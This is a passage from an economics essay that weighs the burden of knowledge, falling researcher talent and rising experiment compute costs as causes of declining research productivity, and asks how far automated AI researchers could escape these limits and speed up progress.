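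During the quantum revolution of the early 20th century, physicists temporarily went against the trend, getting their doctorates and making their great discoveries at younger ages. This happened in no other field. Quantum mechanics replaced much of the foundation of physics, so there was less old knowledge to master first. Depletion alone doesn't easily explain the change, because a rich new pool of ideas would account for a burst of discoveries but not for why the discoverers were younger. However, quantum mechanics was also highly theoretical, which may explain some of the drop in age, since theorists tend to do their prize-winning work earlier than experimentalists do.

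Mathematics is a useful check because mathematicians don't need expensive laboratories. Brendel and Schweitzer (2019), in *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, found a significant rise in the average age at which researchers first publish in a top-ranking journal. Equipment costs can't explain the rise, but tougher competition for space in those journals could.

Hill and colleagues found in a 2025 *Nature* study that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less likely their new work is to have a large impact. They call this the pivot penalty, and Jones (2026) describes their results in the talk *AI in Research & Development*. Their measure of distance runs from 0, for a paper that draws on nearly the same ingredients as the researcher's earlier work, to 1, for a paper in territory completely new to that researcher. The penalty already existed in the 1970s and had grown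 steeper by the 1990s and again by the 2010s. Patents show the same pattern.

A growing penalty for changing fields fits the burden of knowledge well, because newcomers to a field have more and more to catch up on. The existence of a penalty is weaker evidence. People may change fields because their work was going badly, and their new colleagues may overlook newcomers they don't know. However, it's harder to see why these effects would have kept growing for forty years.

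Teams make up for some of the narrowness. Jones finds that inventors who work in teams have kept their breadth while solo inventors have lost theirs. But a team is not a full substitute for one person with all its members' knowledge. Using 24 million journal articles, Jones reports that a paper by two equally productive people has 1.85 times the impact of a paper that either would write alone, and for patents the factor is 1.44. If joint work takes each of them as much time as solo work, impact per person is about 8% lower for papers and 28% lower for patents. Jones also finds that a team's weaker members influence the result more than its stronger ones.

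### Does knowledge really pile up?

Tabarrok doubts that the data show ideas getting harder to find, and he also doubts that the burden of knowledge explains much of the decline. He argues that new theories often make old knowledge unnecessary. Astronomers in the tradition of Ptolemy spent their lives learning a system of circles upon circles. After Copernicus put the sun at the centre, his successors could improve the model by replacing circular orbits with ellipses, without needing the old system.

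This clearly happens, and the quantum revolution in physics is a better-documented case. But complete replacement is rare. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics because it remains an excellent approximation in ordinary conditions. And whoever overturns a theory usually has to know it well, even if later generations don't. Better textbooks and teaching also reduce the burden. But the trends in Jones's data already include the benefits of all the simplification and better teaching over the period, and inventors still started later and switched fields less. Simplification seems to have slowed the growth of the burden but not stopped it.

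Tabarrok's second objection is that specialisation and trade let people use tools without learning most of the knowledge behind them. A software entrepreneur, for example, can buy a laptop without learning how to make its chips. He is right that this kind of specialisation speeds up progress, but the burden that matters in Jones's model is the knowledge one person must hold in her head to notice a useful combination. Even with the laptop, the entrepreneur still has to work out which result in another field would solve her problem.

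He also offers the decay of academic institutions as a rival explanation for the evidence. Ageing networks of reviewers favour established researchers, cautious funders prefer safe projects that need a lot of labour, and universities put more hurdles in front of newcomers. This could explain why academics are older when they make important contributions. Doctorates, for example, grew longer in all major fields between 1967 and 1986, and it's hard to say how much of the extra time went on necessary learning.

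But the explanation fits inventors much less well. Jones finds larger teams and later first patents across every category of patent owner, including companies and government bodies. Problems with academic grants would not obviously make a company's engineers start later. The patent evidence is therefore a stronger sign of a real burden than the university evidence, though neither measures how much that burden has reduced research productivity.

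### Less able researchers

Research productivity may also have fallen because the average researcher is less talented than before. If the people best suited to research become researchers first, a growing profession has to recruit people who are less suited to it. Output per researcher then falls even if researchers need to learn no more than their predecessors did and ideas are no harder to find.

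Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that the average ability of American researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017. Over the same period, the number of researchers grew sixfold, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. In a July 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) extend the period to 2021 and put the fall in average ability at 52.6%.

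Ekerdt and Wu estimate ability mostly from pay. In surveys of American graduates, researchers who leave for other work earn less than those who stay, while people who move into research earn more than graduates who stay in other work. If people who switch are on the borderline between the two careers, borderline researchers are less able than the average researcher. The spread of researchers' pay has also widened since 1960, as one would expect if the profession had taken in people with a wider range of ability. Ekerdt and Wu then look for the distribution of talent that best reproduces these patterns in a model where people decide whether to go to college and whether to do research.

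Nearly all the estimated decline comes from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who become researchers fell, which raised average ability slightly.

The estimated fall of about a half depends heavily on the widening spread of researchers' pay. Ekerdt and Wu hold the distribution of talent fixed, so they attribute the wider spread to changes in who becomes a researcher. But pay also became more unequal among other graduates, and some of that might have happened even with the same people in each job, for instance if employers began to reward top performers more. Ekerdt and Wu do rule out one alternative, that older researchers are still being paid for past successes, by showing that pay spread out just as much among researchers under 35.

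Test scores support this more directly. Two large surveys followed young Americans, one starting in 1979 and the other in 1997. Those who became scientists and engineers had lower and more widely spread scores in the later survey than in the earlier one, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Ekerdt and Wu also cite a study by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, which found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially when Denmark expanded its PhD programmes after 2002.

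Patents are harder to interpret. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s attracted about 43% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu concede that the burden of knowledge could explain part of this, because inventors might now gain less from each year of experience.

The average ability of researchers can fall while many talented people remain outside the profession. In his 2022 lecture, Jones discusses work by Bell and colleagues, who found that many American children with strong mathematical skills never become inventors, especially if their families are poor. Children of inventors also tend to patent in the same narrow class of technology as their fathers, which suggests that exposure matters as well as ability. If recruitment reached more of these "lost Einsteins", the profession could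 grow with less dilution of talent.

Ekerdt and Wu also show why Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort, research spending divided by average graduate pay, doesn't correct for falling talent. Suppose the average graduate becomes half as able and earns half as much. The same budget now hires twice as many people, so measured research effort doubles, although the total ability at work hasn't changed. Correcting for this would require the wage for a fixed amount of ability, which can't be worked out from average pay alone.

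### How much of the decline do human limits explain?

Ekerdt and Wu's results imply that a little under half of the measured β comes from changes in who does research. If every researcher counts equally, the American data from 1960 to 2017 give a β of 1.8. When Ekerdt and Wu allow for researchers' falling average ability, their model's predicted long-run growth rate becomes 1.85 times as high. Long-run growth in this kind of model is inversely proportional to β, so β must fall to about 1.

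Depletion gets worse whenever A rises, but researchers' average ability falls only while their share of the workforce is growing. Ekerdt and Wu therefore call falling ability a transitional source of diminishing returns.

Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for the burden of knowledge. Jones doesn't attempt one. He says one can see the burden either as the real cause of what looks like depletion or as an obstacle on top of it.

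His data allow a rough estimate of how large the effect could be. A first patent at 29 and retirement at 65 leave a career of 36 years, so starting 0.66 years later each decade lowers output per person by about 0.2% a year. The effect of narrower expertise can be estimated from the model's result that team size is the inverse of breadth. Teams grew by 35% in 24 years, so breadth shrank by about 1.2% a year. If ideas fall in proportion to breadth, output per person falls at the same rate. A larger effect would require s above 1, but in the simplified model people would then benefit from training without limit.

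| Human limit | Fall in output per researcher |
|---|---|
| Later start | about 0.2% a year |
| Narrower expertise | at most about 1.2% a year |
| Lower average ability | about 1.2% a year |
| Total | at most about 2.6% a year |

In Ekerdt and Wu's data, the number of researchers rose sixfold while productivity growth stayed roughly constant, so research productivity per head fell by about 3.1% a year. Human limits could account for most of that decline and about half of the 5% yearly decline in research productivity for crops, but less than 40% of the 6.8% yearly decline for chips.

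These shares probably overstate the role of human limits. The rows partly overlap, because less able people may also choose narrower specialisms, and national figures for talent may not apply to chip engineers. The periods also differ. However, team size is only a crude measure of what people know, and the true loss of breadth could be greater. On this calculation, human limits seem to matter a good deal but are unlikely to explain the record in chips by themselves.

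### What the human-limits reading predicts

Comparing young and old fields is a weak test of whether human limits cause most of the decline in research productivity. That explanation predicts a smaller decline in young fields, where newcomers have little to learn, but depletion also predicts rapid progress there, because people have tried few ideas. A better test would compare fields of the same age that require different amounts of prior knowledge.

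Even then, the length of training may be a poor guide, since Jones found that inventors start at about the same age in every field. Team size and the ease of switching fields should be more informative. Output per researcher may not differ much between fields either, because in Jones's model people crowd into the easier fields until all inventors of the same generation contribute equally.

Studying changes within a field over time avoids most of these problems. If human limits make ideas harder to reach, then when a new theory replaces a field's foundations, discoverers should get younger, solo researchers should find it easier to enter from other fields, and research productivity should rise. The depletion of ideas can explain only the rise in productivity.

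On this account, an AI researcher that could master the whole circle at once would face a β of only β_d, however deep the circle became.

Such a searcher should face no pivot penalty. Its lead over people should be largest on problems that combine distant fields, and smallest on narrow ones where a specialist already knows everything relevant. In his 2026 talk, Jones sees this breadth as a creative advantage of AI systems trained on all available text. The lead should also grow as the field advances, because people keep specializing more narrowly. With d = 2 and s = 0.5, it grows by about 41% each time A doubles. If depletion were the only cause of the decline, the lead would stay the same.

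## The case that costlier experiments explain the decline

Research productivity would fall if testing ideas took more and more resources, even if good ideas remained as plentiful and as easy to think of as ever. This would affect AI researchers too, because a training run needs the same number of chips whether a human or an AI proposed it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If an idea has to be tested on a model, say, a hundredth the size of the largest one, the compute for each test has grown at the same rate. The survey also cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its R&D compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on the final training of released models.

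Costlier tests look just like depletion in the historical data. Let the resources needed for one test rise as A^c, so that a fixed budget pays for fewer tests as the field advances. Leaving human limits aside,

measured β = β_d + λc

With λ = 1, β_d = 0.5 and c = 1.5, the measured β is 2 and r is 0.5. In the case where human limits accounted for the same 1.5, a researcher without those limits could raise r to 2. Here the 1.5 comes from experiment costs, so r stays at 0.5 for AI researchers too, although good ideas are no scarcer than in that case.

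The formula fits AI imperfectly, since tests become more expensive as training runs grow, and training runs grow mainly because developers buy more chips. If the stock of chips were fixed, training runs would stop growing. Compute could still limit research, though, because a growing number of AI researchers would be able to run no more large tests than before.

### More researchers, the same computers

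Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month. AI then raises the company's research labour tenfold, but the company gets no new chips. The larger workforce can design experiments more carefully and discard weak ideas sooner. How much faster the company makes progress depends on how well this extra thought can replace experiments.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. A standard formula covers both cases:

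E = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute, L is research labour and E is the research effort they produce together. All three start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other, and is unrelated to the σ in Tabarrok's model. The table shows E when K stays at 1.

| σ | Relation | E with 10 times the labour | E with 100 times the labour | Upper limit on E |
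|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | substitutes | 4.3 | 30 | none |
| 1 | borderline | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 0.5 | complements | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | perfect complements | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With σ = 0.5, the first tenfold increase in labour is quite useful, but each later one adds almost nothing. A company could therefore get a real speed-up from its first AI researchers and still be close to the limit. Benjamin Jones applies similar logic to any research task that machines can't speed up.

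With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, successive doublings of A took 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months when labour alone produced progress. If σ is 0, they take 12, 17, 24 and 34 months, so progress slows instead of accelerating. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the general conditions for explosive progress. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 2 with the equal weights used here. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as A rises. They consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

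### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They reasoned that a company trying to keep costs down will use more compute per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of compute. If wages double relative to that price, compute per researcher should quadruple at σ = 2 but rise by only 41% at σ = 0.5.

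They collected 27 yearly observations of headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and training compute, and ran the analysis in two versions. When the input is raw compute, σ is 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes. When the input is instead the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements.

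The contradiction arises because two prices moved in opposite directions. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies devoted a growing share of their research spending to it, as one would expect if compute can replace labour. But models grew so fast that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages. If companies spent a growing share on experiments even as these became more expensive, they presumably couldn't easily replace them with labour.

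Neither estimate is solid. Adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input. The substitutes result also varies with the data and method. σ falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and calculating compute prices differently gives 0.89, just on the complements side. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar, but that seems too generous a description of the 0.89 estimate.

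The frontier-experiments result has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The estimate near zero therefore depends on how headcount changed. Judging by the later figure of 90% for experiments at OpenAI, a third seems far too low, unless the two sources count experiments differently. Using the wrong constant ratio wouldn't bias σ, but assuming a constant ratio could if the true ratio changed over time.

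Cunningham and eight colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and say it's unclear whether bigger training runs require bigger experiments. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues also call the evidence on compute mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer model of automated AI research, leaves experiment compute to future work.

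### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Bigger training runs would require bigger experiments if new algorithms behaved differently in large models than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the most important new algorithms do behave differently in large models, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They were trying to explain an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithmic efficiency in language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

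They first took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the move to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the individual reductions. Including published estimates for improvements they couldn't test brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

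They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The transformer's compute saving grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. This happens when two designs improve with compute at different rates. If the reducible part of a model's error falls as C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, where C is training compute, the saving grows as C^(b/a − 1). If b is 20% larger than a, a thousand times more compute makes the saving about four times as large.

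Their curves, extended to the training budgets of 2023, imply a 352-fold saving from the early transformer, 3.7-fold from the switch to "Chinchilla" scaling (a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data), and 2.6-fold from everything else they included. Multiplied together, these give a saving of roughly 3,360-fold, and the transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At very small budgets, progress over the whole period may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's Law would give in ten years.

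These figures depend on extrapolation far beyond the models that Gundlach and colleagues trained. They admit that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap, and they ran no experiments on training data. When they vary the difference between the exponents by 25%, the two large contributions still dominate, so the general finding looks more reliable than the figure of 352.

An algorithm that does little for a small model may matter most for a large one, and some could even make small models worse. Tests on small models would then miss these algorithms, so limited compute would prevent researchers from discovering them as well as from using them.

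### Why past returns may look too high

It is also hard to tell from past progress how much researchers contributed, because compute grew alongside their number. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Comparing progress with the number of researchers alone credits them with what the chips contributed.

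In the borderline case of σ = 1 with equal weights, research effort is √(L × K). If β is 0.7 and labour and compute both double, effort doubles, and counting only researchers gives λ = 1 and r = 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If labour doubles but compute doesn't, effort rises by only 41%, so λ is 0.5 and r is about 0.7. A history that seems to point to accelerating progress is thus compatible with progress that slows down once compute stops growing. Chan and colleagues warn of this upward bias, which matters because the central estimates of r that they cite for AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9.

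The problem extends beyond AI. Bloom and colleagues count spending on equipment as part of research effort. Chan and colleagues note that returns would therefore be lower if only the number of researchers rose.

Growing training runs can distort measures of algorithmic progress even if experiments don't need more compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer, invented in 2017, had about a 77-fold advantage over the LSTM at that year's compute budgets and a 352-fold advantage at 2023 budgets, although the two figures use slightly different transformers. Measured efficiency thus rose more than fourfold because budgets grew, without any new idea. The same team gives an extreme example in which developers train the same kind of transformer on ever more compute. Their algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary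 transformer.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales. They suggest, more hopefully, that developers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, developers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent. If so, we can learn little from past progress on small models about what AI researchers could achieve by concentrating on them. This explanation is plausible, but nobody knows how many better algorithms for small runs there are to find.

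### Cheaper ways to test ideas

Researchers don't need to test every idea at full scale if they can predict how large models will behave from small ones. Whitfill and Wu allow for this with a factor x. If an experiment at a thousandth of the frontier's size is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000 and the company can run a thousand times as many. A constant x raises the limit on progress without removing it. For additional research labour to keep contributing to progress when σ is below 1, x has to keep rising, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments.

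Extrapolating from small models to large ones has a mixed record. Chan and colleagues point out that people already use very small models to predict results and could learn to do it better. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly support this, since the transformer's steeper improvement showed up in tiny networks once they compared several sizes. But the rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 put too little weight on training data, and later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models it was based on. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022 with the Chinchilla rule.

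Eth and Davidson (2025) give another reply in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They treat fixed compute for experiments as a major obstacle, but argue that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need and could continue to do so. Whitfill and Wu object that better algorithms make the frontier training run more efficient by the same proportion. A company that uses a third as much compute for research as for training can still run only a third of a frontier experiment.

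Which side is right depends on how good a model researchers need for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If researchers can learn what they need from models of that quality, they can now run 700 tests with the compute that one used to take. If they need models close to the current best, they have gained nothing, because the best models have improved as well. Many questions in AI research probably fall between these extremes, so a 1% gain in efficiency increases the number of tests researchers can run by less than 1%.

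Some advances require almost no experiments on large models. FlashAttention, for example, lets chips perform one of the transformer's main calculations faster without changing the number of operations, and engineers can check its speed and accuracy without training a frontier model. AI researchers should do especially well at such problems. But Cunningham and colleagues observe that code already using half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. They also show that progress can stall if AI improves only one of two necessary steps. If each step takes half the compute, the total can never fall by more than half.

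### Telling costly tests from scarce ideas

Costlier tests and scarcer ideas both lower the number of improvements per unit of spending. If a fixed budget once produced 10 improvements a year and now produces 2, a researcher needs to know how many tests it funded in each period to distinguish between the two causes.

| | Tests per year | Share that succeed | Improvements per year |
|---|---|---|---|
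| Before | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Now, if tests cost more | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Now, if good ideas are scarcer | 100 | 2% | 2 |

A company could fill in such a table from its own records by noting the compute used and the efficiency gained for every idea it tries. The size of the gains matters too, because ideas could also run out by succeeding as often as before but yielding smaller improvements. If the gain per test holds steady while the compute per test rises, the extra compute explains the decline.

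This comparison can mislead because people try only their most promising ideas when tests are expensive, which raises the success rate and could hide a growing scarcity of good ideas. Researchers can correct for this by also testing a random sample of all proposed ideas. Even then, the success rate could fall because people with narrower knowledge propose worse ideas, which would be a human limit.

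Varying research teams' budgets could show how much testing limits research today. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, with AI researchers as a cheaper substitute for extra staff. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If tests are the bottleneck, ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips should barely speed up progress, while extra chips should help a great deal. If tests are cheap and good ideas are scarce, the extra researchers should speed up progress considerably at first, because they can search through more ideas.

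## Which human limits AI researchers escape and which they keep

AI researchers need experiments just as people do, but they don't each have to learn everything from scratch. A developer trains a model (the network behind an AI system) once and can then run as many copies as its computers allow. Copying weakens all three human limits that could lower research productivity: long training, narrow expertise and falling average talent. It also creates some problems that affect human researchers less or not at all.

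| Limit | Human researchers | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent learning | everyone starts from nothing | one training run serves every copy |
| Breadth | each person knows a shrinking share | text from nearly every field |
| Talent as numbers grow | the average falls | every copy is equally able |
| Results that appear after training | people read and remember them | need retraining or rereading |
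| Unwritten know-how | people learn it from colleagues | mostly missing |
| Duplicated work | people differ, which reduces it | copies tend to have the same ideas |
| Errors | often within a colleague's expertise | can be in any field, and hard to spot |

### The cost of training a researcher

Chan and colleagues estimate that a single company could run about 20 million AI researchers, allowing for a factor of ten in either direction. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. The estimate is the first figure divided by the second. It assumes that an expert-level AI system would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems do.

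Suppose that training such a system costs $10 billion, a round number for illustration, and that the company replaces it after a year.

| AI researchers | Training cost per researcher | Training cost per researcher per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $5,000 | $14 |
| 20 million | $500 | $1.40 |
| 200 million | $50 | $0.14 |

Running the copies costs extra. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens when OpenAI released it in 2022, and a better model later cost about 4 cents. At the higher price, a copy using 500,000 tokens a day would cost $10 a day. Neither model was a capable researcher, and one that was could cost much more. The cost should fall over time. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a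 year. At a fourfold annual decline, a $1 billion workload would cost about $250,000 after six years. They caution that useful work may come to require larger models.

Progress can be expensive even when AI research time is cheap. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If an AI researcher costs $24 a day to train and run, the same money buys about 100 days of its work, which may or may not produce a 1% improvement.

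Copying matters so much because AI systems learn inefficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that a person's learning up to adulthood takes the equivalent of 10^24 calculations. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that a model would need 10^29 to become equally capable, which is 100,000 times as many. Training such a model to run only one copy would be very wasteful, but with more than 100,000 copies in use, each copy's share of the calculations is smaller than a person's.

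AI researchers also keep this advantage as knowledge deepens. In the burden-of-knowledge example with d = 2, the amount there is to learn quadruples each time A doubles, and each person ends up covering half as much of the field. If A is algorithmic efficiency and, for a given A, training compute rises in proportion to what a model has to learn, then doubling A quadruples the material but halves the compute needed per unit. Training takes twice as much compute in total, but the same computers can run twice as many copies. The training compute per AI researcher therefore stays the same, and each still covers the whole field.

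### Equal talent, similar ideas

A growing profession has to recruit people who are less suited to it, but every copy of an AI model is equally able. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a λ of 0.75 for human researchers, which means that a hundredfold increase in research effort raises the rate of progress about 32-fold. Citing Ekerdt and Wu, they attribute around half of the apparent loss from adding researchers to falling talent, so they conclude that λ should be closer to 1 for AI researchers. If half of the gap between 0.75 and 1 disappeared, λ would be 0.875 and the same increase in effort would raise the rate of progress about 56-fold.

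The reasoning about talent is sound, but the numbers are uncertain. Bloom and colleagues assumed the value of 0.75 to check their results, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that λ is hard to separate from β in the historical data. Ekerdt and Wu's finding can also be modeled as a lower β, so a forecast that uses it both to raise λ and to lower β counts the effect twice.

Copies of an AI researcher are all equally talented, but their value also depends on how talented they are. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a "world" team in which tens of thousands of people voted on moves suggested by four strong players. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as a sign that ability can matter more than numbers. That would help AI researchers once they surpass the best people, but until then millions of mediocre copies may not replace one exceptional scientist.

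Duplicated work is another reason for a λ below 1, and falling talent isn't the main one. Copies of one model could duplicate more work than people do. Suppose there are 1,000 possible experiments, and each of 1,000 copies picks one of the same ten favourites. Those ten experiments will each be run about 100 times. A shared list of assignments would prevent this, but it wouldn't include experiments the model can't think of.

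### How many researchers can work at once

The equation used so far assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a formula, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which progress rises with the logarithm of research effort. It gives the same result as a λ of 0.75 for small changes from today's level, but a very different one for large changes.

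| Increase in research effort | Faster progress, λ = 1 | Faster progress, λ = 0.75 | Faster progress, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times | 5.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | 100 times | 32 times | 4.5 times |
| 10 million times | 10 million times | 180,000 times | 13 times |

For a huge AI workforce, whether λ stays constant therefore matters far more than whether it is 0.75 or 1. We can't tell from the historical record whether it stays constant because, as Chan and colleagues point out, economists have tested these models only against growth of a few percent a year.

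Trammell (2026), summarising his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that more researchers help only to the extent that they can split the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. A country that doubles all its factories and workers can at least produce the same goods twice, but if it doubles its researchers, they might make the same discoveries twice, which is worth little more than making them once.

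Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. He calls such aids parallelization technology, which also includes software that coordinates teams of AI agents. At any moment, the available technology limits how much research effort a project can use.

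Such a ceiling has two causes in AI research. The first is that some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If a project needs ten training runs in sequence and each takes a week, it lasts ten weeks whether ten or ten million AI researchers work on it. Extra researchers can test more variants each week, but only faster chips or shorter runs would finish the project sooner. The second is that researchers have to coordinate to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine them.

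AI researchers should find coordination much easier than people do. New copies can start with the same knowledge and notes, and they can exchange code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. After that, the outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, it doesn't matter, and progress accelerates whenever r is above 1.
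- If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but takes longer to do so.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but can't make it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell thinks today's copies are severely limited by their similarity. He suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he thinks developers could eventually make AI researchers more varied than people, because networks are far easier to alter than brains.

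His argument shows convincingly that a ceiling must exist, but not that it is low enough to matter. Nobody has measured it. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time. Fixing the time helps separate the effect of adding researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

### What training leaves out

A model's training data end at some date, so AI researchers have to learn about later results in other ways. The developer can train the model further, or each copy can read new papers into its context, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. If a context holds a million tokens and a paper takes up 10,000, a copy can work with about 100 papers at a time. It loses them at the end of the session unless it saves notes.

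The gap between a model's training data and the current state of its field widens as research speeds up. If AI researchers made a field advance ten times as fast, a model six months past the end of its training data would be missing what used to be five years of progress. This is in effect a new burden of knowledge, but probably a lighter one than humans face, because one copy can summarise recent work for all the others, and the developer can spread the cost of retraining over millions of copies.

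Unwritten knowledge is harder to supply. Federico Faggin knew how to turn Ted Hoff's microprocessor into a working chip, but a model trained on every publication of the time presumably would not have. In laboratory sciences, a lot of skill passes from person to person without being written down. AI research leaves more of a record in code, experiment logs and messages, and Chan and colleagues note that AI companies have unmatched data on their own work. A company's own AI researchers might therefore learn much of what its human staff know, but they would still lack what other companies keep secret.

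### The hallway of doors

The first half of Benjamin Jones's 2026 talk is about the potential advantage of breadth. He compares research to walking down an endless hallway of closed doors. Opening a door takes effort, and most lead to a broom closet, but a few lead to a palace, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Researchers can try doors close to what they already know, or walk further along the hallway, where they are less sure what they'll find but might discover something really new.

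Like Weitzman, Jones describes creativity as combining existing things, and he thinks people rely on expertise to pick promising combinations and rule out bad ones. A cook, for example, knows which spices might go together. But each person's expertise covers only a narrow area, which is how he explains the pivot penalty.

AI systems trained on all available text can draw on knowledge from every field, and each question costs very little. Jones's main example is Google DeepMind's GNoME, which learned from known stable materials and proposed about ten times as many new ones. He compares this to labelling unopened doors, which draws people out of their narrow search. He also expects human teams to shrink as AI supplies the expertise that people now need colleagues for. The Wright brothers built an aeroplane as a team of two, whereas designing and manufacturing a modern jet engine requires expertise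 from about 30 PhD disciplines.

Jones's examples don't fit his argument about breadth very well. GNoME and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are specialised systems with a limited set of ingredients. They succeed because they search one area quickly and accurately, and AlphaFold has no information about economics or rockets. Jones says that the most successful discovery tools so far are specialised, while language models have the breadth but make mistakes. The evidence that AI can search better than people is therefore stronger than the evidence that it benefits from covering every field.

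Agrawal, McHale and Oettl make the distinction between breadth and search explicit. Their 2017 model has a parameter for access to knowledge as well as the one for fishing-out. Suppose that A ideas exist and a researcher can draw on A^φ of them. With A = 10,000 and φ (phi) = 0.5, that is 100 ideas. They form 2^(A^φ) combinations. If the number of discoveries rises only with the logarithm of the number of combinations, then

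dA/dt ∝ A^φ, so β = 1 − φ

In this special case, β is 0.5 for a person with φ = 0.5 and 0 for a searcher with access to all knowledge, so narrow knowledge explains the whole decline in research productivity. But that result depends on the logarithm, which amounts to an assumption about how good researchers are at finding useful combinations.

The three economists model this step in more detail in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2024). AI ranks the possible combinations, and researchers test them in order until they succeed or give up. Suppose only one of 10,000 molecules works. Finding it takes about 5,000 tests on average in random order, but only about 50 if the AI reliably places it in the top 100. For a laboratory that can run only 20 tests, the ranking raises the chance of success from 0.2% to 20%, but the laboratory would need 100 tests to be certain of finding the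 molecule. Agrawal and his co-authors conclude that much of the gain from better predictions may be wasted without investment in testing.

### Why the remaining tasks matter so much

The second half of Jones's talk is more cautious, noting that choosing a research direction is often only the beginning of a project. For example, knowing a protein's shape helps with designing a drug, but many experimental steps remain. How much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

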